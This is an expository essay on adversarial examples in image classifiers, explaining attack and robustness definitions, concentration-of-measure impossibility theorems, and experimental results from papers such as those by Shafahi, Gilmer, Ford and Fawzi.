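# Does High-Dimensional Geometry Prevent Machines from Learning Human Concepts Robustly?

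## What would it mean for a machine's concept to match a human one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in these steps, called weights, until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. The best networks agree with people on nearly all new photographs of the same kind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest published accuracy is 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

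In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Biggio and colleagues, showed that this agreement breaks easily. A change to the picture that no person would notice can switch the label, and an attacker who knows the network's weights can often choose the new label. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give the example of a peacock photograph in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. A network that had labelled it correctly returned "scorpion" after a tiny computed change to the pixels, and "Rottweiler" and "toaster" after other, equally invisible changes. They stress that the photograph is not a special case, since experiments suggest that almost any image can be altered to cause such errors.

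Whether such a network had learned the human concept of a peacock depends on what counts as a match. Most definitions in use come from geometry.

### Pictures as points

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, each storing three values, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels by 32, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs, in 1,000 classes), has 150,528. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Every possible 32-by-32 colour picture is a point in the cube [0,1]<sup>3072</sup>, and every point in the cube is a picture, although one picked at random looks like television static.

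A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition in its proofs. The regions leave no gaps, so a ten-class network gives one of its ten labels even to static. People also divide the cube, but much of it fits none of their classes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents human judgment as an "oracle", a function that returns either a class or, for a picture that fits no class, a special garbage answer. In the paper's experiments, a panel of people served as the oracle, and a picture counted as having changed class only if more than 70% of the panel agreed on the new label.

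Calling two pictures close requires a measure of distance. Suppose that an attacker adds a change δ to a picture, with one entry δ<sub>i</sub> for each of the n colour values. Most work uses one of two norms, or measures of size:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of a perturbation, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. A less common choice, ℓ0, counts how many pixels change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size a test allows. The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. Image files normally store each colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight steps.

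The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes to an image. The ℓ∞ budget allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Both distances are short compared with the distance between two random points in the cube, which is roughly 22.6. That figure is the square root of the expected squared distance, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give as 512 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

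### Attacking a network, and training it to resist

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong or different label. A linear classifier shows why small changes can be enough. It multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, shifts the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, this shift equals nε times the average size of a weight, where n is the number of dimensions, so it grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 picture and ε = 8/255, nε is about 96. Random changes of the same size shift the total much less because they mostly cancel out.

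Neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so an attacker can take several small steps and recompute the best direction each time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random change within the budget. For every colour value, it computes whether raising or lowering that value would increase the network's loss, which measures how badly the output fits the correct label. It then moves each value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

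Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget. In principle, an image should count only if no change within the budget makes the network mislabel it. Nobody can check every such change, so the measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack can lower, as Salvatore and colleagues explain. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, for example, a network called MeanSparse labeled 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. An attack better suited to its design lowered that to 73.10%, below the score of the network MeanSparse was built to improve.

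Adversarial training runs such attacks during training. In place of the loss on each example picture x with its label y, the procedure reduces the loss on the worst version of x that the attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f<sub>θ</sub> is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. A network trained this way is called a robust network, though most are less robust than the name suggests. In RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy on unchanged test images and 0.0% robust accuracy. A robust network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leader as of April 2026, from Bartoldson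 and colleagues, has 73.71%.

Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design and found average losses ranging from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

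Whether an input gets "a wrong or different label" depends on what the label is compared with. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three comparisons in the literature. Below, x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, f is the classifier, and c is the true label, which for pictures means the label that people give.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's label has switched.
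- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's label is wrong for the new input. In other words x′ lies in the error set, the set of all inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the human one.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label is wrong for the original input.

These differ as soon as the change alters what a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten "3" that looks like a "5" to people after 20 pixels change. The table compares three possible classifiers on that pair of pictures. The top row shows the behaviour they observed in networks trained to resist small changes.

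| Label for the original, then for the changed picture | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3", then "3" | no | yes | no |
| "3", then "5" | yes | no | yes |
| "8", then "8" | no | yes | yes |

The classifier in the middle row agrees with people both times, yet the attack on it still succeeds under two of the definitions. Diochnos and colleagues point out that any classifier identical to the truth has no errors for an attacker to reach, but can still look fragile under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. They therefore recommend the error-region definition.

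The choice of definition can also make a bad classifier look robust. In a toy problem from the same paper, the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and a rule answers "yes" when every position on its list holds a 1. Suppose the true rule lists two positions and the learned rule lists those two and 38 others. A typical string has about twenty zeros among the forty positions, so changing the learned rule's answer takes about twenty flips on average, and the rule looks robust under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker needs at most three flips to reach a string on which the two rules disagree, because it is enough for the two true positions to hold 1s and at least one of the other 38 to hold a 0.

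All three definitions coincide when the classifier labelled the original correctly and the change was too small to alter the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) say in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that both conditions nearly always hold in practice, because the classifiers are accurate and the perturbations are small. That seems right for ordinary networks and invisible perturbations. It is a less safe assumption for robust networks, which misclassify only after changes that alter the picture more.

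The failure is clearest when large changes to an image are allowed. Tramèr and colleagues took a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it off the correct label. They then altered digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with human labellers on 12% of the results. The guarantee still held, because the classifier kept returning the original label after the changes had turned one digit into another.

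Even the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, about a thirteenth of 0.4, seems to let an attack change which label fits a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the attacked pictures, and by the team's criterion 727 of them no longer fitted their original label. The exact number deserves little weight because the panel was small and all three people belonged to the research team, but each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

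The leaderboard's robust accuracy follows the corrupted-instance definition, so it compares the network's answer with the label of the original picture. In 39% of the 727 cases, the network and most of the human raters gave the same new label, and the benchmark scored each of those as an error by the network.

### Concept alignment, in four senses

So far a "match" has meant matching labels. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes a deeper standard, which it calls concept alignment: AI systems should understand the world through the same concepts that people use. The paper argues that machines need this before they can share human values. The practical goal is for talking with a machine to work as well as talking with another person. One example of failure is a classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

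Rane and colleagues connect the difficulty with an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and nothing in the speaker's behaviour can settle which. The researchers take this to show that using the right words does not prove a shared concept.

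That definition sets a goal and leaves the measurement open. For image classifiers, at least four different things could count as reaching it.

The weakest kind of match is agreement on ordinary images. We measure it by accuracy on unchanged test pictures. The snow classifier, which identifies wolves by the snow around them, could score well if the test photographs also show wolves in snow.

Agreement on nearby images is a stricter requirement, because the classifier must also match people on every image within the budget of an ordinary one. The ordinary network in the leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images but 0.0% robust accuracy, so it meets the weaker requirement and fails this one. Robust accuracy is the usual measure of this agreement, and it is fair as long as truth proximity holds. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the classifier must change its label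 to match them.

The third test is agreement with people on all images. Tramèr and colleagues set roughly this as the goal of robust classification. They want a classifier to agree with the oracle wherever the oracle assigns a class, even on rare and unnatural inputs. Salvatore and colleagues focus on the remaining images, to which people would assign no class. Their networks confidently label some images "cat" that look like pure noise to a person. A classifier that passed this test would also pass the other two, because the set of all images includes ordinary images and their neighbours.

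The last sense is agreement in the features used, meaning the aspects of a picture that lead to the label. The snow classifier fails to match in this sense even when its answers are right. Testing on all images would reveal this fault, since the cube contains wolves on grass and snow without wolves. But it would not reveal every mismatch, because two procedures can return identical labels for every possible input and still compute them in different ways, a problem similar to the one Quine's linguist faced.

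The central dispute is over an impossibility claim that Shafahi and colleagues, among others, have proved for certain kinds of data. It holds that in a space of many dimensions, nearly every member of a class is either already mislabelled or close to a point that the classifier labels differently, however the classifier divides the space. This follows from concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all points in such spaces to lie close to any set of fair size. The claim concerns whether a classifier agrees with people on slightly altered images, and a classifier could be subject to it while matching people on every ordinary photograph.

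The opposing claim is that those proofs require classes that spread widely over the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that real image classes are packed into exponentially small parts of it, and Pal and colleagues have proved that a robust classifier can exist when classes are packed tightly enough and lie far enough apart. These results also concern nearby images, but Rane and colleagues cite related evidence about the features networks use: in robust networks, the pixels that most affect the label form patterns that people find easier to interpret.

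## How can a few errors lie close to almost every input?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that holds 1% of the points can be close to nearly all the rest, whereas in three dimensions a small region is far from most points. The proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable rely on this effect, which is easiest to derive on a sphere.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

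The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the centre, so the coordinates of every point satisfy x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + x<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup> = 1. If we choose a point uniformly at random, the n squared coordinates all have the same average, by symmetry. They add up to 1, so that average is 1/n. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√n in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

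Now treat x<sub>1</sub> as height above the equator. Bastounis and colleagues use Markov's inequality to get from the average to a statement about nearly all points. The inequality bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches some value a: the chance is at most the quantity's average divided by a. With x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> as the quantity and a = 1/√n, this gives

$$P\big(|x_1|\ge n^{-1/4}\big)\le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

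For n = 3,072, at least 98% of the sphere lies within 0.134 of the equator, and the true concentration is much tighter. Klartag (2026) proves in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions* that the chance that a random point's height exceeds t/√n shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−t²/2</sup>, because a single coordinate nearly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. By the bell-curve approximation, 99% of the sphere is within 0.05 of the equator. The choice of pole was arbitrary, so the same is true of every equator.

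### From the equator to any set

An equator is the edge of a hemisphere, which holds half the sphere. So nearly every point is in a given hemisphere or just outside it, and it turns out that any other set holding half the sphere has the same property. The concentration function makes this precise. Write μ(A) for the probability that a random point falls in a set A, and A<sub>b</sub> for all points within distance b of A. Then

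$$\alpha(b)=1-\inf\{\mu(A_b):\mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\}$$

α(b) is the largest share of the space that can be farther than b from a set holding at least half the space. Concentration of measure means that α(b) falls quickly as b grows. On the sphere, it is at most Ce<sup>−cb²n</sup>, where the constants C and c do not depend on n.

Klartag gives a short proof, due to Gromov and Milman. Let A be a set covering half the sphere, and let B be the set of all points on the sphere farther than b from A. Thickening both sets slightly gives them volume inside the solid ball. The midpoint between a point of A and a point of B lies some way below the surface, because the two points are far apart. All such midpoints therefore fit in a smaller ball of radius 1 − cb<sup>2</sup>, whose share of the full ball's volume, (1 − cb<sup>2</sup>)<sup>n</sup>, is exponentially small. But by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality,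 the set of midpoints has at least the geometric mean of the two sets' volumes. Since A is large, B must be tiny.

An older theorem by Paul Lévy, the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, shows that among all sets that hold a given share of the sphere, a spherical cap (the part a flat cut slices off) has the smallest neighbourhood at every distance b. If a classifier has to make errors on 1% of the sphere, those errors are therefore farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single cap. Scattering them in specks or strips cannot increase that average distance, so the average distance to a cap is an upper bound for any error set of the same size.

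### A 1% error set on the unit sphere

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives that when the dimension n is large, a cap holding a share μ of the unit sphere begins at a height of about Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. Since 99% of a bell curve lies below about 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, a 1% cap begins at a height of about 2.33/√n. A point on the equator is about that far from the cap's edge, and half of all points are on the cap's side of the equator, so the median distance to an error is also about 2.33/√n.

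| Number of dimensions | Median distance to a 1% cap | Median distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 1.41 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 1.41 |

On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface is a small disc around the pole, and most places are far from it. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap of errors covering 1% of the surface has its edge almost at the equator, close to nearly all the other points. Twice the distance from that edge to the equator is 0.084, and 99% of the sphere is within that distance of an error.

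Lowering the error rate increases the median distance to the nearest error very slowly. To raise that distance from 0.042 to 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to less than one in 60 million, even if the remaining errors were arranged to make the distance as large as possible.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether trained networks behave this way. They built an artificial problem with two classes: points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The true rule is simple, since a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre. Their theorem covers every possible classifier. If it has accuracy p of at least one half, but less than 1, on the inner sphere, the average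 distance from a random point there to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

An attack still found errors, using a version of projected gradient descent that returned to the sphere after each step. Staying on the sphere kept the point's true class the same, so every success was a mistake by the network. With pictures this can be ambiguous, because a perturbation may alter what people see. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

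Nobody knows the network's true error rate, because it made no mistakes in 20 million tests. If the rate were one in ten million on the inner sphere, the formula would allow an average distance to the nearest error of up to about 0.23. The network's errors were therefore only somewhat closer than they had to be.

For less accurate networks, the team could measure both the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error. They trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights, on training sets of different sizes, and took both measurements at several stages of training. The average distance was always close to the theoretical maximum for the error rate. A few measurements were slightly above it, which is possible because an attack does not always find the nearest error and sampling adds noise. On this problem, then, rearranging the errors could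 barely have increased the distance, and the networks were vulnerable because they had errors at all. The number of dimensions also mattered. When the team repeated the first experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although that does not prove there were none.

### Other concentrated spaces

Pictures do not lie on a sphere, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) showed that very little of the argument depends on the sphere's shape. Its theorem uses only the concentration function, and the proof has two steps.

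Suppose errors make up more than α(b) of the inputs. If half the inputs were farther than b from every error, then by the definition of α, at most α(b) of all inputs could be farther than b from that half. But the errors would all be that far away, and they make up more than α(b). So more than half of all inputs must be within b of an error. The definition also applies to this set, so at most α(b′) of all inputs are farther than b′ from it, and the rest are within b + b′ of an error. When α falls quickly, almost every input is therefore within a modest distance of an error.

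The result covers every space in which α falls rapidly, and mathematicians already knew of many such spaces. Mahloujifar and colleagues list Gaussian distributions, the uniform distributions on the unit cube and the unit ball, permutations, and strings with independent entries. On the unit sphere, the distance needed to reach an error shrinks as n grows, but in the cube it does not. Klartag calculates that two random points in the cube are typically √(n/6) apart, so the distance to an error still shrinks relative to the distance between points.

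For strings, distance is the number of entries that an attacker changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality by Talagrand for strings of n independent entries. It shows that if a set S covers a fraction μ(S) of the space, the strings within b changes of S cover at least 1 − e<sup>−b²/n</sup>/μ(S). With a 1% error set and 3,072 entries, 169 changes (5.5% of the entries) are enough to reach an error from 99% of strings. With 150,528 entries, 1,178 changes (0.8%) are enough. These numbers are upper bounds, and the true ones may well be lower because the general method gives looser constants than an exact isoperimetric inequality.

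### Why noise misses the errors and a gradient finds them

Ordinary noise rarely reaches these nearby errors, again because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. A random direction is a random point on a sphere. If the pole is in the direction of the nearest error, nearly all random directions lie close to the equator, almost at right angles to the direction of the error. In n dimensions, only about 1/√n of a random change's length is towards the error. If the boundary between two labels is flat, a random change must be of the order of √n times as long as the shortest attack to cross it, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture.

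Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove an exact version. Let a flat boundary pass at distance ε from an input, and draw a random change from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

An attacker who can compute the gradient of the loss avoids this difficulty. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and for a flat boundary it points along the shortest route across. Finding it takes little computation, because the procedure is the same one used in training. A single calculation gives the attacker a direction that random search would have to find by chance among thousands of dimensions.

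Sutton and colleagues also measured the difference on real pictures. They trained a separate small network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and found a successful attack for about 90% of test pictures. For each of those pictures, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several maximum lengths. The table compares their median results over several class pairs with the chance that their formula allows for a single random change.

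| Maximum length of random change, relative to the attack | Flat-boundary limit for one draw | Attackable pictures mislabelled after at least one of 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | less than 10<sup>−192</sup> | 0.17% |
| 5 times | about 3 × 10<sup>−28</sup> | 2.57% |
| 10 times | about 10<sup>−7</sup> | 40.57% |

Random changes twice as long as the attack almost never worked, but they still worked far more often than a flat boundary allows. At ten times the attack's length, a flat boundary gives each random change a one in ten million chance of success, so 2,000 draws should have fooled the network on about one picture in 5,000. The actual rate was far higher. Either the boundaries curve towards the pictures, or the attack missed some closer errors. A flat boundary therefore explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but doesn't predict how much weaker. On ImageNet, where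 n is about 50 times larger, random changes up to ten times as long as the attack succeeded on only 2.5% of attackable pictures for one standard network and 1.4% for another.

Even a low error rate on noisy pictures can show that an attack exists. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to a picture, with standard deviation σ for each colour value, and assumed that the noise left the correct label unchanged. If a classifier with a flat boundary errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, its nearest error is exactly −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) from the clean picture, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture. If the classifier errs on 1% of such copies, its nearest error is 0.23 away, more than 20 times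 closer.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with results from several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that most test pictures lay near the predicted line. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat model predicts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed the most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted. A robust network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a real exception because it resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

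The same paper contains a result that does not require a flat boundary. It uses the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions, in which a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) takes the place of the cap. Applied to the noisy copies of one picture, the inequality implies that the median distance from a copy to an error is at most −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) for any classifier. This concentration theorem applies to real photographs without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed, because the experimenter chose the noise. It guarantees errors near the noisy pictures, which look grainy to people, but not near the clean ones.

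The two teams differ on whether training with noise is a useful defence. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce the share of pictures open to attack, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. Both findings can be right if training with noise moves the boundary a little farther from the pictures but leaves most of them within an attacker's reach.

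### Where the first errors come from

All the theorems above begin with an error set that is not empty. They take a mismatch between the classifier and the true labels as given, and prove that geometry places it near almost every input. If the mismatch is zero there is nothing to spread, so, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note, these results apply only to imperfect classifiers. (Shafahi and colleagues use a different definition of an adversarial example to cover error-free ones.)

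On the concentric spheres, a classifier without errors exists and training can produce it. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which rotates the input, squares each coordinate, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. This network is correct everywhere if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them were in that range, and the network had no adversarial examples.

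Trained on only one million points, the same kind of network again made no mistakes in 20 million tests, yet well over half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The team estimated its error rate at less than one in ten billion, so no practical amount of random testing would have distinguished it from the perfect network. Errors can be this rare because the wrong coefficients offset one another on a typical point. The total is an average of all 500 coefficients, weighted by the point's squared coordinates. For a random point, these weights vary widely, but they add up to 1 and none of them is large. The total is therefore close to the plain average of the coefficients, and those that are too high make up for those that are too low. An attacker moves the point along the sphere towards an axis with a wrong coefficient until that coefficient dominates the total.

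Even when the team set all the coefficients correctly and continued training, an attack could find errors again within 1,000 steps, although the average loss kept falling. This happened because training rewarded better performance on typical points, which hardly depends on any single coefficient.

How far these theorems apply to images depends on whether images are as spread out as the theorems require. Gilmer and colleagues doubted this even for MNIST. They could construct a 1% error set that was on average 6.59 from the digits, while the errors of an ordinary network they trained were only 1.3 away. High-dimensional geometry alone therefore did not force that network's errors to be so close.

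## Do the impossibility theorems cover a classifier that makes no errors?

A classifier that makes no errors has no error set for concentration of measure to expand, but it still has boundaries between its labels, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem about them. Under the corrupted-instance definition they use, even a perfect classifier can fail, because a change may move a picture across a correctly placed boundary.

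### The theorem on the unit cube

The theorem treats the pictures of a class as random points in the cube [0,1]<sup>n</sup> and makes two assumptions. The first is that the probability density of the class never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, and a class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube has density 10 there. The second is that the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, which can fail for one label at most. The boundaries may have any shape. For a random picture from the class, the chance that the classifier mislabels it, or that a change of Euclidean length at most ε gives it another label, is then at least

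$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Shafahi and colleagues printed 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected this in 2026 by going back to the original proof.

That proof borrows from the bell curve. Take n independent normal random numbers and apply Φ, the cumulative distribution function, to each. Every result is uniform between 0 and 1, so together they give a uniformly random point in the cube. Φ is never steeper than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so this step shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. Carried over to the cube in this way, the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions implies that the set A<sub>ε</sub> of all points within ε of a set A satisfies

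$$\mathrm{vol}(A_\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{vol}(A))+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Now let A be everything outside the region with the class's label. A fills at least half the cube, so nearly all of the cube is within ε of A. Only pictures in the small remaining volume are safe. Since the class's density never exceeds U, a picture drawn from the class is safe with probability at most U times that volume. A standard estimate of the bell curve's tail gives the formula.

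With U = 1 and ε = 1, the subtracted term is 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class is mislabelled or has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. But U = 1 is an extreme case, because a density on the cube that never exceeds 1 must equal 1 everywhere. The class is then spread evenly over the whole cube, so a classifier that assigns it at most half the cube mislabels at least half of the class without any perturbation.

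A classifier can be error-free only if the classes do not overlap, and then U has to be larger. Ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube have U = 10, and the formula still guarantees that at least 93.1% of pictures have adversarial examples at ε = 1. The inequality from the proof raises this to 99.9% because it accounts for each class filling only a tenth of the cube. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, it gives 94%. If the CIFAR-10 classes were spread out this way, a classifier that made no errors on unaltered pictures would have a robust accuracy of at most about 6%.

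The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but the more dimensions there are, the smaller a change of length 1 is relative to the distance between typical points. Two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart at CIFAR-10 size and about 158 apart at 224 by 224 pixels. A change of length 1 spread evenly over all the colour values alters each value by 4.6 steps out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and by two-thirds of a step in a 224 by 224 picture.

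The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. With ten equal classes and perturbations of up to 8/255, it guarantees adversarial examples for only 13% of a class. A better proof would not raise this figure much, since Shafahi and colleagues report that some sets in the cube nearly reach this limit. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

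### Attacks aimed at a chosen label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, and the region with that label may be small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. They assume that every label fills at least a share V<sub>0</sub> of the cube, where V<sub>0</sub> does not depend on n. The proof first widens the target region until it holds at least half the cube, which takes a distance of at most

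$$\varepsilon_0=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

Widening the region by a further ε, as in the untargeted theorem, puts all but a fraction Ue<sup>−πε²</sup> of the original class within ε + ε<sub>0</sub> of the target. The extra distance ε<sub>0</sub> is 0.86 for ten equal regions and 1.48 for a thousand.

The distances in the table come from applying the cube inequality directly, which gives a slightly tighter bound than this two-step one. Each class fills its own region evenly, so the classifier makes no errors.

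| Number of equal classes | Distance within which 99% of a class can get another label | Distance within which 99% of a class can get any chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 2.93 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the extra distance an attacker needs to choose the label becomes negligible, relative to the total, as n grows. This is true if the attacker may change each colour value by a fixed average amount, because ε then grows with √n while ε<sub>0</sub> stays the same. It is not true for a fixed share of the class. With 1,000 classes, the guaranteed distance is then about six times as long when the attacker chooses the label, whatever the number of dimensions. Even this longer distance, 2.93, is very short compared with 158.

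Their experiments agree with the general trend. They attacked the most robust network they had trained for each of three collections of images at four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Forcing a chosen label always required a larger change than causing any misclassification, but the gap in mean squared change narrowed as the images grew, and they found no pair of original and target labels for which the attack was impractical. These results do not confirm the theorem, because they also found that real image classes do not have the bounded density it assumes.

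### Pictures from a smooth generator

A density limit rules out data that lie on a thin surface within the cube, where the density is infinite. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced it with an assumption about how pictures arise. A generator g, such as a neural network trained to produce realistic images, takes a vector z of d independent normal random numbers and turns it into a picture g(z). In the simplest version of their theorem the generator is smooth, in the sense that moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt. If no label has more than half the probability, the share of pictures that a change of length η can move to another label is at least

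$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

A change of length 2L is therefore enough for 83% of pictures. To judge whether that is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescale the pictures so that their average length equals that of z, about √d. If L is 1 after rescaling, the change is a fifth of a typical picture's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

The proof is the same as for the cube, with g in place of Φ. (Applying Φ to each entry is itself a smooth generator, with L about 0.4.) The proof also shows that the changed picture can be another output of the generator, so it can be as realistic as the original.

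Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and estimated the generators' smoothness. The table gives the size of the change, as a percentage of a picture's length, that is enough to switch the label of a quarter of the generated pictures.

| Data and network | Error rate | Limit for any classifier | Measured, if the result must be a generated picture | Measured, for any change |
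|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, large network | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, same design, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

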